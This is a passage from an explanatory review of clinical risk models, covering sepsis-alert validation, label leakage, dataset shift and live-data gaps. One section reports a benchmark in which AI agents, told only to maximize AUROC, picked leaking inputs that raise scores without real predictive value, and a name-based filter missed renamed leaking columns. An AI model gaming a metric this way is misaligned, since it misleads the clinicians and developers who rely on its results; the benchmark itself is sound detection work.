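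Another possible explanation for the overall drop is that the model had less data early in the stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. Kamran and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they divided the sepsis patients into five groups by the number of orders at the first sign of treatment. The model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met in all five groups, although the gap shrank as the number of orders grew. The drop was therefore not confined to patients with almost empty records. However, this check did not equalize the data, because the later window still contained more within each group.

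In a second, more informative check, they built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two windows, a drop of 0.09, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. So more than half of the Epic model's drop could have happened without any use of orders. The remaining 0.06 is not an exact measure of clinical judgment's contribution. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that suspicion also prompts staff to take more measurements, and that moving the cut-off changes which patients and predictions are compared.

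### Why the AUROC fell below 0.5

The confidence interval for the 0.47 (0.46 to 0.48) lies entirely below 0.5, so the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Kamran and colleagues describe the result as no better than random, but a model with no predictive value should score about 0.5.

The likeliest reason is the length of the windows. The median sepsis patient met the criteria 5 hours after admission, and the window closed even sooner if an order came first. The median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. With one score every 20 minutes, that is at most 15 scores for the first patient and 258 for the second, and each hospitalization counts by its highest score. If the scores were independent random numbers, the chance that the highest of *m* scores beats the highest of *n* would be

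*m* / (*m* + *n*) = 15 / (15 + 258) ≈ 0.05

so the AUROC would be about 0.05 rather than 0.5. Real scores change slowly over a stay, which makes the effect far weaker, but it pushes in the same direction. This assumes that the windows of patients without sepsis ran until discharge, which Kamran and colleagues do not spell out in the main text. If those windows also closed at the first culture or antibiotic order, the imbalance would be smaller.

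Selection may also have contributed. Clinicians tend to act when a patient starts to look ill, and the window closes when they act, so what remains of a sepsis patient's record mostly covers the period when nothing looked wrong.

Window length also affects the 0.87, probably raising it. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, about three times as long as the others, so they had more chances to reach a high score. The fall from 0.87 to 0.47 therefore exaggerates how much the model relied on clinicians. The study is still good evidence that the model's first version gave Michigan little or no early warning. At the threshold the hospital used, that version flagged only one in five sepsis cases before anyone had ordered a test or treatment.

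### Version 2 before clinicians' recognition

Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on version 2 at their four health systems. They ended each sepsis patient's window at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, or when the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, whichever came first.

| Health system | AUROC before clinicians' recognition | Drop from the AUROC before Sepsis-3 | Median lead over clinicians, in hours |
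|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.80 | 0.02 | 7.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.89 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| MetroHealth | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.2 |

The lead times cover only the cases that the model caught. At Oregon, the lead was roughly zero in a quarter of them.

Version 2 performed much better, but comparing its 0.80 to 0.90 with 0.47 overstates the improvement. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, while Wong and colleagues also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median patient without sepsis left after about five hours, and such short stays inflate the AUROC, as they did at Tufts. It is fairer to compare the two versions on the same patients in the four-system study. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 there before clinicians recognized sepsis, and Wong and colleagues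 conclude that version 1 did not maintain even moderate performance in that period. They list its use of antibiotics as an input among the likely causes of its poor results.

Both versions are limited because the study's Sepsis-3 classification requires a culture and antibiotics. It therefore counts patients whose sepsis everybody missed as not having sepsis, even though an alert would be most valuable for them.

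### AI agents that choose their own inputs

Researchers have started to let AI agents build clinical models, and the agents can reintroduce leaks that a careful statistician would remove. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, asked agents to build models that predict death in hospital and let them choose the inputs. The options included information that nobody has at admission, such as the length of the stay. (This is different from benchmark contamination, where a model has already met the test questions during training.)

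LeakBench detects leaks by tracing each input back to the fields it came from. An input passes only if all of those fields were available by the prediction time, and an input with no declared source fails. In one test, Bao and colleagues gave the leaking columns innocent-sounding names, such as "severity index" for length of stay. A filter that looked for forbidden names had caught the leak in all ten runs before the renaming and caught it in none afterward, while tracing still caught it every time.

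In September 2026, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose a leaking input in 10 out of 10 runs when told only to maximize AUROC. When they were also told to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither chose one in 10 runs. Older models had followed that instruction less reliably in August, when DeepSeek's model chose a leaking input in nine out of 10 runs and GPT-4o did in four, though Bao and colleagues no longer have the full logs of those runs. A run with Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leak under both instructions.

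Bao and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose, and they make no claim about intent. For the September runs, it is simpler to say that nobody had told the agents when the prediction was due. A simple procedure with no language model, which repeatedly adds the input that raises the score most, also chose every leaking input in all ten runs.

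Leakage was hard to detect from the AUROC, which it raised by only 0.07 on 430,731 real admissions. It raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes PPV across all levels of sensitivity, by 0.38. But the simple procedure chose the same leaking inputs even when it optimized this second measure.

Clinical experts have not yet checked LeakBench's rules, and the tracing method accepts whatever source an agent declares. The method also checks only timing, so a sepsis model that relied on blood culture orders would pass.

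### Finding leaks, and deciding which ones matter

Ramadan and colleagues recommend handling late data by using the time each item entered the hospital's database, because other timestamps often record when something happened rather than when anyone could have known about it. They also want papers to state when each class of input becomes available. Checking the most influential inputs as well takes little effort, and it would have exposed the code for brain death immediately.

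Testing on later patients does not reveal every leak. A model used in Maine to predict new cases of high blood pressure had done well on data from the following year. Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos (2021) argued in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that leakage undermined it. Patients who take a drug for high blood pressure usually have the diagnosis already, a problem that UCSB Library's *Data leakage* uses as a teaching example. This is also true of the following year's patients, so testing on them would not expose the leak.

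Researchers can test whether a model depends on clinicians' suspicion by comparing it with a model trained only on clinicians' orders, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose, or by evaluating only the predictions it made before the first sign that clinicians had recognized the condition. Yang and colleagues advise repeating the second test with several different signs, since each is imperfect. A doctor may write down a concern hours after having it, and a lactate order may be routine. In the Michigan study, 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, standard bundles of tests and treatments, so some may not reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis in that patient.

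If a developer claims that a model recognizes a change before clinicians do, Yang and colleagues also ask for a blinded review. Reviewers would look at each patient's record as it stood at a given hour, without seeing the model's output or what happened later, and judge whether a change was already recognizable. This is expensive, but a hospital could do it on a sample.

Whether a model's reliance on doctors' orders is a fault depends on its purpose. A manager who needs to know how many beds the hospital will need tomorrow can use a model that draws on what doctors already suspect. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models for staffing, planning and estimating the prognosis of groups of patients. They also propose comparing a model based on doctors' actions with one that analyzes scans directly. If the doctors' actions imply low risk but the scan model predicts high risk, either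 the scan model is wrong or the doctor has missed something, and someone should review the case.

I find the defence convincing for those uses, but it does not cover a product sold as an early warning.

Even for planning, a model that relies on clinicians' orders depends on local ordering habits. If one hospital tests lactate in every patient with a fever and another only in patients who look gravely ill, a lactate order signals a much higher risk at the second hospital. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that such differences between doctors may be why developers have to retrain models for each new hospital.

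## Changes in patients, hospitals and practice after validation

Differences in ordering habits between hospitals are one form of dataset shift, which is a difference between the data researchers validated a model on and the data it meets in use. With X for the model's inputs and Y for the outcome, three things can change: the mix of X, how common Y is, and the relation of Y to X. (Software can also change X by extracting the same data differently, with no change in patients or care.)

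### What each shift does to the measures

The formal definitions below follow *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021). P(Y given X) is the risk of outcome Y for a patient with inputs X.

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Can rise or fall | Holds, if the model had every patient's risk right |
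| Prior probability shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Holds | Fails |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | Can fall or barely move | Fails |

PPV can change under all three.

A covariate shift changes the AUROC because the AUROC depends on how much patients differ from one another. A model can easily rank the patients in a ward where half are dying and half are nearly well, but not in one where everybody is moderately ill. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop arose because the outside patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike.

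Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the direction of cause can suggest which shift to expect. In prognosis, a patient's present condition causes the later outcome, so hospitals that attract different patients differ in P(X), and calibration should hold. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the hospitals differ in P(Y), and the AUROC should hold. He checked this on 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models, and the AUROC did vary more for prognostic models. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, so the test was weak. A sepsis alert is part diagnosis and part prognosis, so the argument doesn't guarantee that either calibration or the AUROC will hold.

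Concept shift is the most troublesome of the three because a hospital can't detect it from the model's inputs. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups and predicts each group's risk of death correctly. Then the hospital adopts a new treatment.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths before | Deaths if the treatment halves every risk | Deaths if it helps only the high-risk group |
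|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 2% | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Medium | 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| High | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.4% | 74 | 37 | 42 |
| AUROC | | | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

If the treatment halves every risk, the model still ranks patients almost as well as before, but it predicts twice as many deaths as occur. A hospital that intervenes at a predicted risk of 8% would still treat the 200 medium-risk patients, whose real risk is now 5%. If the treatment helps only the high-risk group, the ranking is wrong too, because those patients now have a lower risk than the medium-risk group.

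### The same model at different hospitals

In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues tested Epic's first sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained each hospital's figures from them.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
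| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, which is plausible. A higher sepsis rate cannot lower the AUROC by itself, so the patients must differ in some other way. For example, a cancer patient without sepsis may well have the same abnormal blood counts and vital signs as one with sepsis.

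Nine hospitals is a small sample, though. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is about −0.8 across all nine, but only about −0.2 without hospitals A and B. The evidence therefore comes mostly from these two hospitals, which were among the three busiest, had high sepsis rates and poor results, and may be unusual in ways nobody measured. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, the second version of the model similarly ranked patients less well at the two large referral centres than at the two systems with community or safety-net hospitals, although shorter stays at the latter also inflated the AUROC.

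Calibration can vary even more than ranking. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. For a new group, the 95% prediction interval for the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could see anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many.

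### The same hospitals in later years

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before while its calibration worsened. Van Calster and colleagues report its results on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted a death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The ratio of predicted to actual deaths rose from 1.4 to 2.7, but the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Patients had become older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which would raise the predictions, while surgery and the care around it had improved.

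Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance over nine years. The AUROC held at roughly 0.75, but the models overpredicted kidney injury as its rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

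Other studies had mostly similar results. In the review by Guo and colleagues, calibration got worse over time in all 11 studies that checked it, while the AUROC or a similar measure got worse in three of the 12 that checked one. All three used data from the same Boston hospital, and at least two concerned a change in its record system. The review included only studies that had tried to fix a shift, so it probably overstates how often calibration fails.

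#### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Practice can also change within weeks. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) then counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan and three other health systems. It compared the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after.

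| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have equaled 14% of the smaller number of patients. The rest of the rise came from new alerts.

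The study established that the workload rose by 43% when staff had little time to spare. People often cite it as a case of a model failing under dataset shift, but the researchers didn't measure accuracy. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

#### Two later studies of drift

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, training them on earlier years and testing them on later ones, up to 2021. No AUROC changed significantly from year to year. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the specialist heart and diabetes hospital, but not for kidney injury at either. The researchers suspect that the labels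 explain this difference. They identified delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, but kidney injury from laboratory values, which coding policy does not affect.

The researchers report in their abstract that alerts did not surge during the pandemic. But at the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the sepsis rate stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have fallen from 14% to 10%. The rise in alerts began before COVID-19, and the researchers link it to records containing more observations each year. They found no significant change in net benefit.

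The AUROCs were stable, mostly between 0.90 and 0.98, but they could have stayed high even if the models' early warnings got worse. The discharge codes gave no time of onset, so the researchers scored each model at the end of the stay and counted an alert as correct even if it came after the diagnosis. The study also only simulated deployment, using old records, and several of its authors work for Dedalus, a health software company.

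*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied four systems in live use for 18 to 24 months. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, started near 1 for all four. After the first six months of use, it averaged about 0.7 for the deterioration and sepsis models and 0.85 to 0.89 for a diagnostic and an imaging model. The AUROCs fell by 0.02 to 0.07, mostly after the slopes had fallen. The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patients.

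This is weak evidence on its own. It comes from one author and one healthcare organization, and outsiders can't check it because the systems are anonymous and the data are restricted. The comparison of causes rests on fewer than 100 monthly data points. The confidence intervals are about as wide for a system with 1.24 million predictions as for one with 68,000, although the larger system's intervals should be narrower. Kopanitsa describes the work as conceptual and methodological in the limitations section. The finding that calibration fails before ranking is believable mainly because the data from the veterans' hospitals and heart surgery also support it.

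### Shortcuts in medical images

An imaging model can depend on a correlation that holds only at the hospitals that supplied its training data, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a recognizable mark on the image. A model can then predict pneumonia from the mark. The mark does not help predict pneumonia at a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone. Testing the model on held-out images from the first hospital does not reveal this problem, because the mark predicts pneumonia in those images too.

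The best-known early case is a 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The model picked up traces of where an image came from, and its accuracy varied widely between hospitals despite strong results on held-out images. It belongs to an older generation of image classifiers, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often current classifiers err.

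The problem returned in the pandemic, when models trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals, according to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The researchers had expected training images from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts, but models trained on them also did well on internal tests and poorly on images from elsewhere.

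Van Calster and colleagues describe a hip fracture model that shows roughly how much shortcuts can contribute. Its AUROC was 0.78 on held-out X-rays. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractures only with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched the images on scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered them. The first drop doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, since age and falls do predict fractures. The second is more worrying, but part of it may be due to label leakage rather than the scanner, because an urgent order reflects a doctor's suspicion of a fracture.

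### What hospitals can do about it

Local validation means testing the model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. It can reveal a poor AUROC or poor calibration from any of these causes, but it needs enough patients with the outcome, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200. Blood clots occurred in 0.7% of stays in the Vanderbilt trial, so collecting 100 cases would take about 14,000 stays, or roughly a year at that hospital. Using the hospital's past records is quicker but has all the weaknesses of retrospective validation.

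If only the calibration is off, recalibration is the cheapest repair. The usual method converts each predicted risk *p* to its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and adjusts that:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

The hospital estimates *a* and *b* from recent patients. Changing *a* moves all the risks up or down, and changing *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. Guo and colleagues found that this kind of repair improved calibration in every study that tried it, but often did not improve the ranking. This is expected, because any positive *b* leaves patients in the same order. In the example with the new treatment, recalibration would bring the predictions close to the true risks if the treatment had halved every risk. It could not help if the treatment had worked only for the high-risk group, because the model would still rank those patients above the medium group.

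Retraining can correct how a model ranks patients because it re-estimates the relation between inputs and outcome. It needs more data than recalibration, and in the studies Guo and colleagues reviewed, it often improved calibration no more than recalibration did. Their review describes a sensible procedure that tests several updates on recent patients and picks the simplest one that does about as well as the rest. Retraining is also risky if the new records include patients whom staff treated because of the model's alerts.

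The evidence for local retraining is weaker than its popularity suggests. The four-system study of Epic's second sepsis model did not compare the tuned model with an untuned version, and the model's scores were still not interchangeable between hospitals after tuning. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

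In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested retraining more directly, with a model that predicted death within two weeks and records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals, instead of only the academic or only the community ones, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both types of hospital, although the gain varied a lot among the community hospitals. For a small hospital, adding data from its neighbours may therefore be a reasonable alternative to training only on its own patients.

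They also built a drift alarm that does not wait for outcomes. It compares the model's predictions for recent patients with those for earlier ones and tests whether they differ by more than chance. The alarm detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, which were accompanied by a 0.12 drop in AUROC for patients with respiratory disease. It did not go off when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, which doctors use to detect heart damage. In a simulated deployment, retraining the model whenever the alarm went off improved its performance during the pandemic.

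Such an alarm can only detect shifts that change the model's predictions. In the treatment example, the patients and their predicted risks stay the same, so the alarm would never go off, even though the model would predict twice as many deaths as occur. The alarm can also go off when the patients have changed but the model is still accurate. A hospital therefore has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, even though the outcomes arrive later.

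## Differences between research data and live hospital data

A model can receive different inputs in live use than in testing, even when the patients and their care stay the same. Researchers usually work from a copy of the hospital's records made after staff have completed and corrected them. A live model has to use whatever has reached the system by the time it runs. This difference is called infrastructure shift, the part of dataset shift that comes from how software extracts and processes the data rather than from changes in the patients or the time period.

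### How one patient ends up with two records

Ötles and colleagues describe how software at the University of Michigan copied most of the health record into a reporting database every night and from there into a research warehouse. An entry took between a day and a week to arrive, which was fast enough for research but too slow for scoring current patients. The team therefore built a second route that delivered current medications, vital signs and ward locations within eight hours. They allowed eight hours because nurses may take a whole shift to enter information that isn't urgent.

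The table shows how the two routes could differ for a hypothetical patient at 08:00 on one day.

| Item | Live data at 08:00 | Research data a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure taken at 07:30 | Absent, because the nurse enters it at 08:15 | Present, with the time 07:30 |
| Blood sample taken at 06:30 | Result pending | Result present, with the time 06:30 |
| Antibiotic order | Active for ten days | Cancelled that afternoon |
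| Type of stay | Observation | Inpatient |
| Ward | Yesterday's ward, because the transfer feed is down | Correct ward |

The differences in the first two rows arise because each entry has one time for the event and another for when staff could read it. *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System on the Rapid Response* reports that vital signs took an average of 45 minutes to reach the record without wireless monitors and 4 minutes with them. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports median delays of 1.2 hours for laboratory results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports in the public MIMIC database. If researchers select data by the time of the event, they include results that nobody could have read at the time of the prediction. These are often the most useful results for prediction. *MILM* (2026) reports that about 2.7 laboratory values per intensive care stay were pending when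 a model made its prediction at 24 hours, and most were recent measurements.

Late entries do not always affect a model's measured performance. In *TWICE* (2026), a study of intensive care patients, about 10% of notes were dated earlier than they were created. Changing every note's date to the time staff filed it lowered the average AUROC across 44 prediction tasks only from 0.844 to 0.843. However, the model's inputs included each note's type but not its text, so a misdated note could reveal little.

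If a record entry reflects the outcome, using it for a prediction dated before the entry was made is label leakage. Infrastructure shift also includes differences that cause no leakage, such as two programs assigning different codes to the same ward.

### Splitting the gap at Michigan

Ötles and colleagues measured how much these differences reduced the performance of their *C. difficile* model, a logistic regression trained on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. The model recalculated each patient's risk daily from 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. They compared its performance in the silent run, from July 2020 to June 2021, with its performance on warehouse data from the same months a year earlier.

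That comparison changes both the year and the data route. To separate them, the team later extracted the 26,864 stays from the silent year again, this time from the warehouse. This gave them three datasets: *D*<sub>ret</sub> (the earlier year, from the warehouse), *D*′<sub>ret</sub> (the silent year, from the warehouse) and *D*<sub>pro</sub> (the silent year, live). With *p* as the performance measure and *f* as the model, subtracting and adding *p*(*f*, *D*′<sub>ret</sub>) splits the performance gap in two without changing the total:

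gap = [*p*(*f*, *D*<sub>ret</sub>) − *p*(*f*, *D*′<sub>ret</sub>)] + [*p*(*f*, *D*′<sub>ret</sub>) − *p*(*f*, *D*<sub>pro</sub>)]

The first bracket measures the effect of time by comparing two years of data from the same route, and the second measures the effect of infrastructure by comparing data on the same patients from two routes. A positive number in the table always means a loss.

| | AUROC | Brier score |
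|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| Loss from time | −0.005 | 0.023 |
| Loss from infrastructure | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Total loss | 0.011 | 0.026 |

The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rose slightly in the second year, but the switch to live data lowered it by more. Change over time accounts for almost 90% of the worsening in the Brier score. The abstract describes the performance gap as "primarily due to infrastructure shift", but that is true only of the AUROC.

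Even for the AUROC, the evidence is weak. The total gap was small, and neither it nor the 0.016 attributed to infrastructure was statistically significant. The silent year contained only 188 infections. The researchers also calculated the confidence intervals by resampling each dataset independently, although the live and re-extracted data cover the same patients. Keeping each patient's live and re-extracted data together when resampling would probably have given a narrower interval for the infrastructure part.

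Because more than 99% of stays had no infection, the Brier score is close to the average squared risk that the model assigned to uninfected patients. Its rise from 0.163 to 0.186 means that the model assigned higher risks overall in the second year. Higher risks would also push more patients over a fixed alert threshold, which may be why PPV fell even though infections were no rarer.

The second year also fell during the pandemic, when the hospital had opened new units for COVID-19 patients. Ötles and colleagues suspect that the model's target infection became easier to predict. The −0.005 is therefore a poor guide to how the AUROC would change in an ordinary year.

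### Tracing the loss to particular inputs

Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and warehouse data on at least one patient-day, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences affected performance, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version and recalculated the AUROC. They did this for the first half of the silent run, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

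Replacing the record of medications from the previous 90 days raised the AUROC to 0.787. The next largest gains came from replacing current medications (0.005) and ward locations (0.003). Replacing the vital signs lowered the AUROC by 0.003, so late or backdated vital signs do not seem to have hurt this model, which had only 17 vital-sign inputs.

Medication history mattered most, even though records of the past should already be settled. The warehouse was up to a week behind, so the team had to fill in the most recent days from the live tables. They also used the code for the type of stay to decide which earlier visits counted as hospital admissions, and staff can change that code later. The gain of 0.018 is larger than the whole infrastructure loss for the year. This can happen because the gain covers a different period and the effects of separate swaps don't have to add up. The swap results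 have no confidence intervals, so the smaller effects may be noise.

The live route also failed completely on 10 of 356 days, so the model produced no scores on those days. For 46 stays, the highest live and warehouse scores differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of them, the patient had been in hospital during many of the failed days. These stays were only 0.2% of the total and hardly changed the AUROC, but a hospital using the alerts could have missed some of those patients.

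A swap that raises the AUROC does not prove that the live data were wrong. If the two routes coded a ward differently, the hospital can fix the live route, which may improve live performance. If the warehouse contains a correction that staff made days later, that correction cannot reach the live model in time, so the warehouse figure was too optimistic and should be lowered. Ötles and colleagues found both kinds of difference but did not measure how much of the 0.016 came from each.

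### Live tests at other hospitals

The loss was larger at Stanford. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) trained 12 models on warehouse data to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal, then ran them silently on the live record for five weeks. All 12 AUROCs fell, by 0.01 to 0.08 and by about 0.05 on average. The models shared patients and software, so these are not 12 independent results. The test data also came from 2015 to 2021, while the live data came from 2023. The researchers suggest three possible causes: changes over time, data missing in live use and imperfect translation between the two databases. They could have separated the effect of time from the other two by extracting data for the same five weeks from the warehouse, as the Michigan team did.

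Other models lost very little performance on live data. The Duke mortality model that Brajer and colleagues tested had almost the same AUROC live as on old records. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) evaluated models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at three German hospitals. Between old records and live data, the average AUROC went from 0.830 to 0.831 on the day of admission and from 0.948 to 0.942 at discharge. Some individual results changed more. At one hospital, the AUROC for delirium on admission fell from 0.853 to 0.809. The lead researchers worked for Dedalus, which made the software. They had trained the models on partial as well as complete records to cope with missing data. This may have helped, but the study did not test it.

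### A fuller model that lost its advantage

Incomplete live data can also change which of two models looks better. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) worked with three London hospital sites that need to know how many patients will go to intensive care after planned surgery. Their core model used 31 routine inputs, such as the planned length of the operation and laboratory results. A fuller model used 38, including information from forms that staff fill in when they book and assess patients before surgery. The researchers added up patients' individual risks to forecast the number of beds and compared both models with the beds staff had requested in the record.

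The table gives results for predictions made one day before surgery. The bed error is the root mean square error, a measure of the typical daily error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Measure | Data | Core model | Fuller model | Bed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Past | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| | Live | 0.88 | 0.88 | – |
| Bed error, site A | Past | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| | Live | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
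| Bed error, site B | Past | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| | Live | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Bed error, site C | Past | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| | Live | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

The fuller model matched or outperformed the core model at every site on past data, but did worse at every site on live data. The booking and assessment forms were 85–95% complete in the past data but only 45–55% complete in the live data, while laboratory results were about equally complete in both. On past data, bed requests used without a model had the lowest error at every site, so a hospital that relied on this test would have concluded that it didn't need a model. The error was probably low in part because staff had filled in many of the requests by the time the researchers extracted the records.

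However, the live test lasted only three weeks and included 710 operations, 81 of which led to intensive care. The models' AUROC intervals overlap almost completely, and there were too few days to calculate intervals for the bed errors. The share of patients who went to intensive care was also lower than in the past data (11.4% against 16.5%), so the live patients may have been different. That could explain why both models got worse, but it is a less obvious explanation for why their ranking reversed, since both scored the same patients. The completeness figures are the strongest evidence in the study.

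### A smaller model for live use

A hospital can avoid unreliable inputs by leaving them out, but doing so appears to have made a model for predicting death after surgery perform worse. Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, cut the model at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 58 inputs to 32 so that it could run on live data. The smaller model's AUROC was 0.874 in the abstract and 0.870 in the results section, compared with 0.925 for the original.

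The two figures have the outcome, the type of model and the university in common, but little else.

| | Original model | Live model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 58 | 32 |
| Period | 2013–2018 | Live from May 2021 to December 2023 |
| Patients | Inpatients and outpatients | Inpatients only |
| Sites | Two hospitals and six outpatient centres | The hospital with the sicker patients |
| Repeat operations | Included | First operation only |

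The change in patients could lower the AUROC by itself. The live test had no outpatients, and outpatients having minor surgery rarely die, so a model can easily rank their risk below that of seriously ill inpatients. Wingert and colleagues list these differences but consider the smaller number of inputs the likely reason for the drop. However, they also report that 24 of the dropped inputs were timestamps that had hardly affected the model's output, which makes that explanation doubtful.

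One of the other inputs was the procedure code, which was not available until after the operation. The original model therefore could not have run before surgery as tested, and 0.925 was never a realistic target for live use. To measure how much the missing inputs lowered performance, the researchers would need to run both versions on the same past inpatients. To measure infrastructure shift, they would need to run the 32-input version on live and re-extracted data for the same operations.

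### Making the research data resemble the live data

Developers can remove some of the difference before a live test. Albu and colleagues describe reusing the code that extracted the research data when the model goes live, so that the same entry is translated the same way in both settings. Developers can also choose inputs that staff seldom revise. The Michigan team replaced medication orders with records of the doses that patients actually received. Orders appear earlier, but doctors often cancel or change them, so the team accepted a delay to get data that stay the same.

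Neither step recovers what the record looked like at a past moment, because hospital databases often overwrite old values. Ötles and colleagues want databases to preserve their earlier states, as Netflix did for its own data. An easier alternative is to save the inputs each time a live model runs. Sun and colleagues saved these inputs and could then test other models on the data that had been available at the time. When they gave each hospital's live inputs to models from the other hospitals, the average AUROC at discharge fell from 0.942 to 0.863.

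Saved inputs take time to accumulate, especially for rare outcomes. Michigan's silent year produced 188 infections, while the warehouse had supplied 1,589 for training.

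## How acting on predictions changes the outcomes they are judged by

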